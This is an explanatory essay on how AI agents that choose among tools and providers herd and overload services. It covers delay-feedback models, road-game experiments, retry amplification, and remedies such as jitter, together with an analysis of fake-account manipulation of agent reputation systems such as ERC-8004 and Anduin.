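Choosing a server from old load reports can be worse than choosing at random. Islam (2017), in *Network Load Balancing Methods*, simulated one dispatcher and five servers, with jobs that took one second on average. Sending each job to the server with the shortest reported queue worked better than random choice when reports arrived every two seconds, but did worse when they arrived every four. Results improved when the dispatcher added its own recent jobs to the last reported queue lengths. An agent could also count its own recent jobs, but it can't count the jobs that other agents have sent.

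A small model shows how delay and the strength of the reaction work together. Let d(t) be the number of percentage points by which A's share of requests exceeds half. In each round, the agents together correct a fraction k of the imbalance in a report that is m rounds old:

d(t + 1) = d(t) − k × d(t − m).

With k = 1 and a current report, they remove any imbalance in one round. With k = 1 and a report one round old, A's share might run 60%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 40%, 50%, and then repeat this cycle for ever. The swings die out only if

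k < 2 sin(π / (4m + 2)).

This limit is 2 for a current report, 1 for a report one round old, 0.28 for five rounds and 0.15 for ten. In the status page example, a 5-point imbalance moved 55% of the traffic, so k was 11. No agent can work out k from its own behaviour, because k depends on how many others respond to the same report.

More realistic traffic models have a similar threshold. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, modelled drivers who choose between two roads and are more likely to take the one with the shorter reported travel time. Small imbalances faded when the delay was below a critical value, but above it, traffic swung between the roads by growing amounts until both jammed.

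### Fifty agents and two roads

Language models can also react to what they expect other agents to do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 agents the same daily commute. If n of the N drivers choose a road, it takes

20 + 80n/N minutes.

If the agents split evenly between the roads, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. If 50 agents chose by coin flip, the average would be 60.8 minutes. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning. Each could see which road it had taken on each of the last five days and how long the trip took, and it chose a road without knowing what the others would do that morning. The researchers varied the traffic report and ran each version ten times, with each run lasting 60 days.

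| Shared information | Median travel time | Average share on the busier road | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 98% | Almost everyone changes roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 min | 73% | Swings that become smaller |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 min | 63% | Close to balance |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min | 97% | Almost everyone stays on one road |

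None of the four did as well as choosing by coin flip. Without a report, agents still synchronised through their own experience. In one run, 29 of the 50 agents were on the slower road, and all of them switched the next day. Of the other 21, 19 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road.

With the warning, by contrast, hardly anyone took the emptier road, apparently because agents expected others to rush there. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the busy road needs 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes, but could cut that to 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes by switching alone. Agents rarely did so, and all ten groups were still stuck when the researchers extended the runs to day 100.

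Replacing the warning with travel times broke the pattern, but the next day between 96% and 100% of the agents chose the road that had been emptier and jammed it. Average travel times later fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

The effect was weaker in other model families. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model got stuck on one road. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini, whose average with the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to 70.0 at low effort and 74.7 at medium effort, but more reasoning is not a reliable fix. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck in every run, even with the tip alone.

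People did much better than GPT agents. With yesterday's travel times, twelve groups of 20 people averaged 62.0 minutes, while groups of 20 agents averaged 73. With the tip and warning, people averaged 61.8 minutes and agents 96. People's habits varied much more than the agents' did. Some people consistently followed the report and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced.

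Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in 24 further groups of 20, all with the tip and warning.

| Group | Group average | People's average | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |

As the number of agents rose, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. This lowered the group's average but left the agents, and any users they might have been acting for, worse off.

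### Would agents do this with tools?

This was a road game, and no agent called a tool. Several things must hold before the result carries over:

- The providers must slow down noticeably as requests increase, and the agents must account for a large part of those requests.
- The agents must choose at about the same time, using the same or very similar information.
- Similar models must make the choice themselves, without a router that spreads their calls.
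- The providers must not add machines quickly enough to absorb the crowd.

A large search company with plenty of spare capacity would probably fail the first condition, but a small service might meet it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mentions that programs collecting training data accidentally took down small code-hosting sites. One widespread error can meet the second condition, even without a public status page, by sending many agents to the same fallback. Popular models also tend to prefer the same tool descriptions. But agents in the road game were prompted to think about how other drivers would react, and an agent looking up a ferry time has no particular reason to think about how others will react.

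A second experiment more closely resembled choosing among tools. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to send to a simulated server. Server A accepted six jobs per round and B accepted two. When agents running GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, each of the 12 groups sent all 16 jobs to A, then the ten rejected jobs to B, then the remaining eight to A. This left two jobs unfinished after three rounds, although a good split would have finished all 16 in two. Without these counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the groups finished sooner.

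### How retries multiply the load

Overloaded hosts drop requests, and, as Roussopoulos and Baker point out, clients then have to send them again. Suppose every call to a service times out and the agents' software retries each one three times. A service that normally receives 1,000 requests per second then gets 4,000, just when it is least able to answer them. If each call fails with probability p and the software allows r retries, the average number of calls per request is

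1 + p + p² + … + pʳ.

If an agent retries a failed call up to three times, each request produces 1.875 calls on average when half of the calls fail, and 4 when all of them do. Retries at different levels multiply. If the model tries a search tool four times, and the underlying software makes four calls for each attempt, a single search becomes 16 calls.

Retries also raise p by adding load, so a small overload can grow quickly. Suppose A, B and C each receive 700 requests per second and can answer 1,000. A fails, and its users' agents fall back evenly on B and C, which now receive 1,050 requests each, only 5% more than they can answer. If B turns away the surplus at random, 50 of every 1,050 requests fail all four times, so

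p⁴ = 50 / 1,050, which gives p ≈ 0.467.

B answers 1,000 requests per second, which is a share 1 − p of its calls. With p = 0.467, calls settle at 1,000 / (1 − 0.467) ≈ 1,880 per second. The retries don't help users as a group, because B would answer just as many requests without them. The outcome is worse if rejecting calls uses B's computing power, or if B keeps working on requests whose senders have given up.

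Tests of tool failure that run one agent at a time don't measure this effect. An agent that retries after every temporary fault scores well on them, even if a thousand such agents would prevent a failing service from recovering.

### Breaking the loop

Agents herd only when they read the same signal, react strongly to it and act at the same time. Herding does harm only if their combined demand exceeds what a provider can handle. Each remedy addresses a different one of these conditions.

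| Remedy | What it breaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among good providers | One signal no longer produces one choice | Some requests go to a slightly worse provider |
| Averaged or varied signals | Agents no longer react to the same momentary reading | Each agent knows less about the current state |
| Gradual shifts | A reading moves only part of the traffic | Agents are slow to leave a failing provider |
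| Delays with jitter | Agents no longer act at the same moment | Users wait longer |
| Capacity limits | The crowd can no longer overload a provider | Some requests have to wait or go elsewhere |

If each of the 100 agents in the first example tossed a coin to choose between the two providers, more than 60 would choose the same one in only about 3.5% of seconds. If each provider could answer only 55 requests per second, one of them would be overloaded in 27% of seconds. When there are many providers, an agent can pick two at random and call the less busy one, much as Prequal probes a few random replicas. With 20 providers, the least busy one then receives requests from 10% of the agents instead of all of them.

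In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), models turned an identifier into a decision by applying a threshold to its leading digits, so agents with the same identifier would tend to decide alike. The models did follow a random number when they received one. Ordinary software should therefore draw the number.

Averaging reports over time smooths out brief peaks but makes the information older. In the model by Krall and colleagues, averaging increased the traffic the roads could carry when delays were long, but reduced it when reports were almost current. Giving reports to only some drivers had a similar effect, because the others chose at random, which dampened the swings.

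Each agent can also receive a different signal. In *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control*, Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2018) added separate random noise to the cost figures each simulated agent received. With the right amount of noise, 40 agents came close to the lowest possible total cost. Too little noise would leave them moving together, and too much would make the figures useless. In the road game, the median was 65 minutes when only 5 of 20 agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 when none received the warning and 95 when all did. In the server experiment, two models completed more jobs when each agent was given a different number, with no instruction on how to use it.

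Withholding information from agents can do more harm than herding does. Ezaki and colleagues also tested a server that had recovered while its status report still showed an outage. Groups running Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 19.8% of deadlines when they could see recent request counts, which revealed that the server was working again, and 74.0% when they couldn't. No format is safe for every model, either. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), numerical summaries synchronized GPT agents and histograms did not, while Claude agents showed the reverse when the task linked the agents more strongly.

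**Moving traffic gradually** keeps k small. *A delay-based routing metric* (Jonglez, Boutier and Chroboczek, 2014) describes a network router that averages its delay readings, treats all very long delays alike, and changes routes only when the new one has looked better for a while. On two identical, congested links it still switched back and forth, but only about every five minutes. Moving traffic gradually also slows the response to failures. A group that moves 15% of its remaining traffic away from a broken provider in each round still sends it 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the original traffic after ten rounds. The software should therefore make an exception for clear failures, as the router did when it lost a route completely.

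In *Measuring Response Latencies Under Asymmetric Routing*, Shobhana, Chien and colleagues (2025) shifted traffic from slow servers to fast ones, but limited how much they added to servers with out-of-date delay readings. The 99th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, was on average 37% lower than with a balancer that ignored delay. This comparison doesn't show how much the limit itself contributed.

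**Delays with jitter.** Jitter is a random addition to a waiting time. If 1,000 calls fail together and each agent retries after exactly two seconds, the provider receives 1,000 calls at once. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to ten seconds, the provider receives about 100 calls per second, and the average user waits five seconds. Agents can usually pause because, as *ToolSched* (2026) notes, the interface to the model doesn't fix when the agent must send its next request. Jitter spreads retries out but doesn't reduce their number, so the software also needs a limit. If retries are capped at 10% of the original requests, a total failure raises the load by 10%, instead of the 300% that three retries per request would add.

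Roussopoulos and Baker also tried fixed contracts, in which each host announced the highest rate it could handle and computers divided their requests in proportion to those rates, regardless of current load. The smallest host was overloaded for about 35% of its requests, medium-sized hosts for 14% and large ones for 0.1%. Weighted by host size, about 2.5% of all requests went to an overloaded host, compared with 40% when hosts reported their spare capacity every second. A fixed contract doesn't go out of date when traffic changes, but it fails if a host promises more than it can deliver, and chance peaks can still overload small hosts.

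Agents can also share a limit on their own side. *HiveMind* (2026) describes 11 coding agents that used the same key to a model provider and so shared one rate limit. It proposes a scheduler that decides when to send each agent's requests. The scheduler has to cover everyone who uses the provider's capacity, which is feasible within one company but not among strangers. If only one agent holds back, its user waits while other agents use the freed capacity, so the provider of a public service has to enforce the limit. Even then, the limit protects the service only if rejected agents don't retry immediately.

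## Can agents rely on ratings from others?

An agent that looks up a ferry once a month makes only a few calls a year to each search tool. After five calls to a tool that is right 90% of the time, the measured accuracy is typically off by 13 percentage points, which is too much to distinguish the tool from one that is right 80% of the time. If a thousand such agents pool their results, the typical error shrinks to 0.4 points. Pooling also helps an agent judge tools it hasn't used, because others may have tried them.

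A company can pool the results of its own agents because it controls them all, but strangers' ratings are harder to use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that deal with unknown parties on the open internet, where no central authority sets the rules. Such an agent can't easily tell whether a hundred ratings come from a hundred customers or from one.

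### How fake accounts move a score

Suppose provider C has 20 honest ratings that average 60 out of 100, and its owner wants an average of 90. If an average of m comes from n honest ratings, the number of fake ratings of 100 needed to reach a target τ is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ) = 20 × 30 / 10 = 60.

Using the median rating stops one extreme value from moving the score far, but it doesn't protect against many fake ratings. With 20 honest ratings, 21 fake ones form a majority and can set the median to 100, so an attacker with sixty Sybil identities would have more than enough.

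Usage counts are no safer. If a marketplace ranks tools by number of calls or customers, C's owner can use fake accounts to call C repeatedly, and any money those accounts pay returns to the owner. Two colluding providers can inflate each other's counts in the same way.

Paid praise is harder to detect because the accounts belong to real people who may have used the tool. Even honest ratings can be less independent than they look, because agents that run on the same model may accept the same wrong answers.

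### Ratings on a public blockchain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the real-world use of ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent that offers a service, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and operators.

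The researchers collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. Declared services don't necessarily work.

ERC-8004 doesn't set a scale for ratings. The same field holds scores out of 100, scores out of 5, yes-or-no values and revenue in dollars, and the standard's built-in summary is a plain average. Because the field accepts almost any number, a single rating can move that average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it to zero.

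Even if the software limited ratings to between 0 and 100, one extra rating of 100 would lift the typical agent's average to 90. The median fee for submitting a rating was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither a claimed proof of payment nor a link to a task, so nothing showed that the rater had used the service.

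### How reliable is the flagging?

To find coordinated raters, Xiong and colleagues traced where each account got its first money, since a new account needs someone to send it a small sum for fees. If several raters' first money led back to the same account, the researchers flagged them as a possible group. They then removed the flagged raters' ratings and recalculated each agent's average.

| Blockchain | Raters flagged | Rated agents with flagged ratings | Rated agents left with no ratings | Median change in score where some ratings remained |
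|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 26.4% | 15.8% | −11.0 points |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 81.4% | 77.9% | +9.1 points |
| Base | 90.6% | 96.2% | 86.8% | +0.2 points |

On Ethereum, the agents most worth choosing were the most affected by flagged ratings. Of 253 rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 205 (81%) had flagged ratings. Removing the flagged ratings left 61 of these agents with no ratings. The other 144 had both flagged and unflagged ratings, and their median score fell by 15.9 points.

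Attackers may deliberately inflate the ratings of the most valuable agents, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, but an agent with a real service probably also attracts more ratings of every kind, so it is more likely to have at least one flagged rating. Part of the 15.9 points could also come from the mixed scales. If an agent has a flagged score of 100 and an unflagged score of 1, meaning "reachable", removing the flagged rating lowers its average from 50.5 to 1, even if both ratings are honest.

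The flagging is uncertain, and the study gives no error rate. A currency exchange that sends money to thousands of unrelated customers could appear to be coordinating their ratings. A monitoring company that scores every registered agent from several accounts would also be flagged, even if its scores were accurate. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged ratings usually didn't lower the scores, which means many of those ratings can't have been simple praise.

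The method can also miss real manipulation. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. The ratings look clearly fake, but the operator funded the accounts through a program on the blockchain, and the flagging rule leaves out accounts funded that way. The flagged shares are therefore good evidence of widespread coordination but not a count of fake ratings.

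Claimed proofs of payment didn't help distinguish good ratings from bad ones. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with such a claim were flagged, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. ERC-8004 doesn't check these claims, so a rater can enter anything.

### Ratings that depend on who is asking

When accounts are nearly free to create, an attacker can use fake ones to copy the whole pattern of an honest provider's customers and ratings. A rating formula that treats all accounts alike must then give the copy the same score. One solution is to start from something the attacker can't copy, such as the payments already made by the agent asking for a rating. Two agents may then see different ratings for the same provider.

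*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a rating from payment records. It follows routes from a buyer to a provider the buyer has already paid, then to another customer of that provider, and then to a new provider. Each link's limit is the total of the payments along it. The maximum flow is the largest amount that could pass from the buyer to the new provider without exceeding any of these limits.

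Suppose a buyer has paid $8 to search provider B. C's owner creates 1,000 fake customers, and they pay C a million dollars. Apart from fees this costs nothing, because the owner controls both sides. To connect the fake customers to the buyer, the owner must also have them pay B, and B keeps that money. If they have paid B only $5 in total, then

flow to C ≤ min(8, 5, 1,000,000) = 5.

No amount of further trade between C and its fake customers can lift the flow above 5, and neither can another thousand accounts.

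An honest provider, D, might have two real customers, one who has paid B $8 and D $6, and another who has paid B $4 and D $10. The routes through them could carry 6 and 4, but the buyer's link to B carries only 8, so D's flow is 8. Any other popular provider reached through B would also get 8. In the Anduin tests, such ties for the top score affected 78% of buyers.

The researchers therefore prefer an amplified version, which multiplies the buyer's link to B by the number of B's customers who have also paid the new provider. For D, the link can carry 2 × 8 = 16, and the flow rises to 10. C still can't get more than 5, because the limit on what its fake customers have paid B hasn't changed.

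The proof of this limit assumes that the attacker doesn't own any provider the buyer already pays. If C's owner secretly owned B as well, that owner would get the $5 back. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover a provider that serves people well for months and then starts cheating.

### What does a 20% attack cost mean?

Ramji and colleagues collected data on 66.1 million payments made between 23 March and 26 August 2026 through x402, a protocol for paying for individual web requests. They came from 162,882 buyers on 16 blockchains and totalled $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

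The researchers calculated ratings using data from the 90 days before 21 June and tested them on 813 buyers who paid an unfamiliar provider in the following 30 days. To simulate attacks, they added an invented provider and as many fake customers as the attacker wanted, then calculated the least the attacker would have to spend for that provider to reach a given rank with all 813 buyers.

| Ranking rule | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-5 place | Cost of a top-25 place |
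|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

The amplified rating was about as accurate as counting the customers who also use the buyer's existing providers, but first place cost 23 times as much. The paper's claim that manipulation costs 20% of buyers' spending is based on this $8,259 and the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days. A place in the top five costs only 4% and may be enough if the agent reads a shortlist and C has written a persuasive description.

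If running the service cost nothing, an attacker would still profit by capturing more than a fifth of the buyers' spending over the next three months. The limit is also not very informative about attackers who want something other than sales, since $8,259 might be a small expense for a provider that steals emails.

The accuracy figures measure whether a rating predicts which provider a buyer will pay next, not whether that provider does good work. Agents usually pay before they see the answer, and 51.1% of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment, so many buyers may have been disappointed and never returned. A rating can also predict purchases well by reproducing the preferences that popular models share. When the researchers counted the separate days on which a buyer paid a provider, the amplified rating predicted 25.5% of next purchases, which suggests repeat business is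 a better signal than the amount spent.

The researchers did this work at Circle Research, part of the company that issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. Circle therefore benefits if agents pay this way. An independent test that measured answer quality would be stronger evidence.

### Adding reports of competence

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a rating that includes quality directly. In AgentRank-UC, each calling agent regularly reports how often it called another agent, how often the call succeeded, and how good, slow, costly and risky the results were. A marketplace turns the reports into a usage score and a competence score. In both, credit passes along calls, so a call from a highly rated agent counts for more. The final rating is proportional to

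usageᵖ × competence¹⁻ᵖ,

where p, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on usage. With p = 0.5, a popular but mediocre agent with a usage score of 0.40 and a competence score of 0.10 gets √0.04 = 0.20. One with 0.25 on both gets 0.25 and ranks higher, although the two scores add up to the same total.

The protection against fake traffic is weaker than Anduin's. AgentRank-UC distributes a share α of the usage credit through calls and the rest through fixed starting shares. If colluding agents hold a starting share v, their part of all usage credit is at most

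α + (1 − α)v.

With α = 0.85 and v = 0.05, they could still collect 86% of it.

The competence score has to provide the remaining protection, and the proof assumes that collusion doesn't change this score. But AgentRank-UC calculates a caller's competence credit by multiplying the number of calls by a measure of their quality, so extra calls between colluders can raise their competence scores even if every report is true.

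False reports would raise them further. Digital signatures show who sent a report but don't prove that it is correct, and colluders who control both ends of a call can make their records match. The proposal includes random audits of 1% to 5% of the reported relationships, which might catch some of the colluders.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested AgentRank-UC only in simulation, with 100 agents. When a group of 5 to 10 mediocre agents called one another repeatedly, AgentRank-UC gave them much less weight than a ranking by usage alone. However, the simulation drew the result of each call from the called agent's true ability, so the colluders inflated their usage but never misreported how well the calls went.

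### Can honest newcomers still be found?

Stronger protection against fake accounts usually makes it harder for a good new tool to get its first customers. Anduin can't rate a provider for a buyer until another customer of the buyer's existing providers has paid that provider, and it can't rate any providers for a buyer with no payment history. Its tests included only providers with at least two customers, so they don't show how new providers would fare. A new provider could get into the ranking by making payments from its own accounts, but then it would face the same costs as an attacker.

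AgentRank-UC gives every agent some starting credit, so newcomers always have some visibility. But if 100 agents have equal starting credit and an attacker registers another 900, the attacker gets 90% of the total. Krishanamachari and Rajesh therefore propose limiting the influence of new identities at first, unless they have put down a deposit or passed a stronger identity check. Under this rule, an honest developer without money or credentials has to wait before their agent can gain full influence.

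Reserving some traffic for unrated tools has the same problem. Suppose a marketplace sets aside 1,000 low-risk calls a day for them. Ten honest newcomers would get 100 calls each, but if an attacker added 990 fake tools, each honest newcomer would get only one. A $5 deposit per tool would cost the attacker $4,950, but it would also keep out some hobbyists who offer a useful free service.

Independent testing could give a newcomer a record before it has any customers. ERC-8004 includes a planned registry for such tests, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks by May 2026. Someone would also have to pay the testers, and a provider might recognise the tests.

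An agent can limit the damage from a false rating by treating it as a small number of its own calls. If it counts a public rating of 90% as ten calls and then gets five right answers in ten calls of its own, its estimate is

(0.9 × 10 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 70%.

If the agent had counted the rating as 1,000 calls, its estimate would still be almost 90%. The agent also needs a starting guess for tools with no rating. A generous guess gives honest newcomers their first calls, but it also rewards a provider that abandons a bad record and registers again under a new name.
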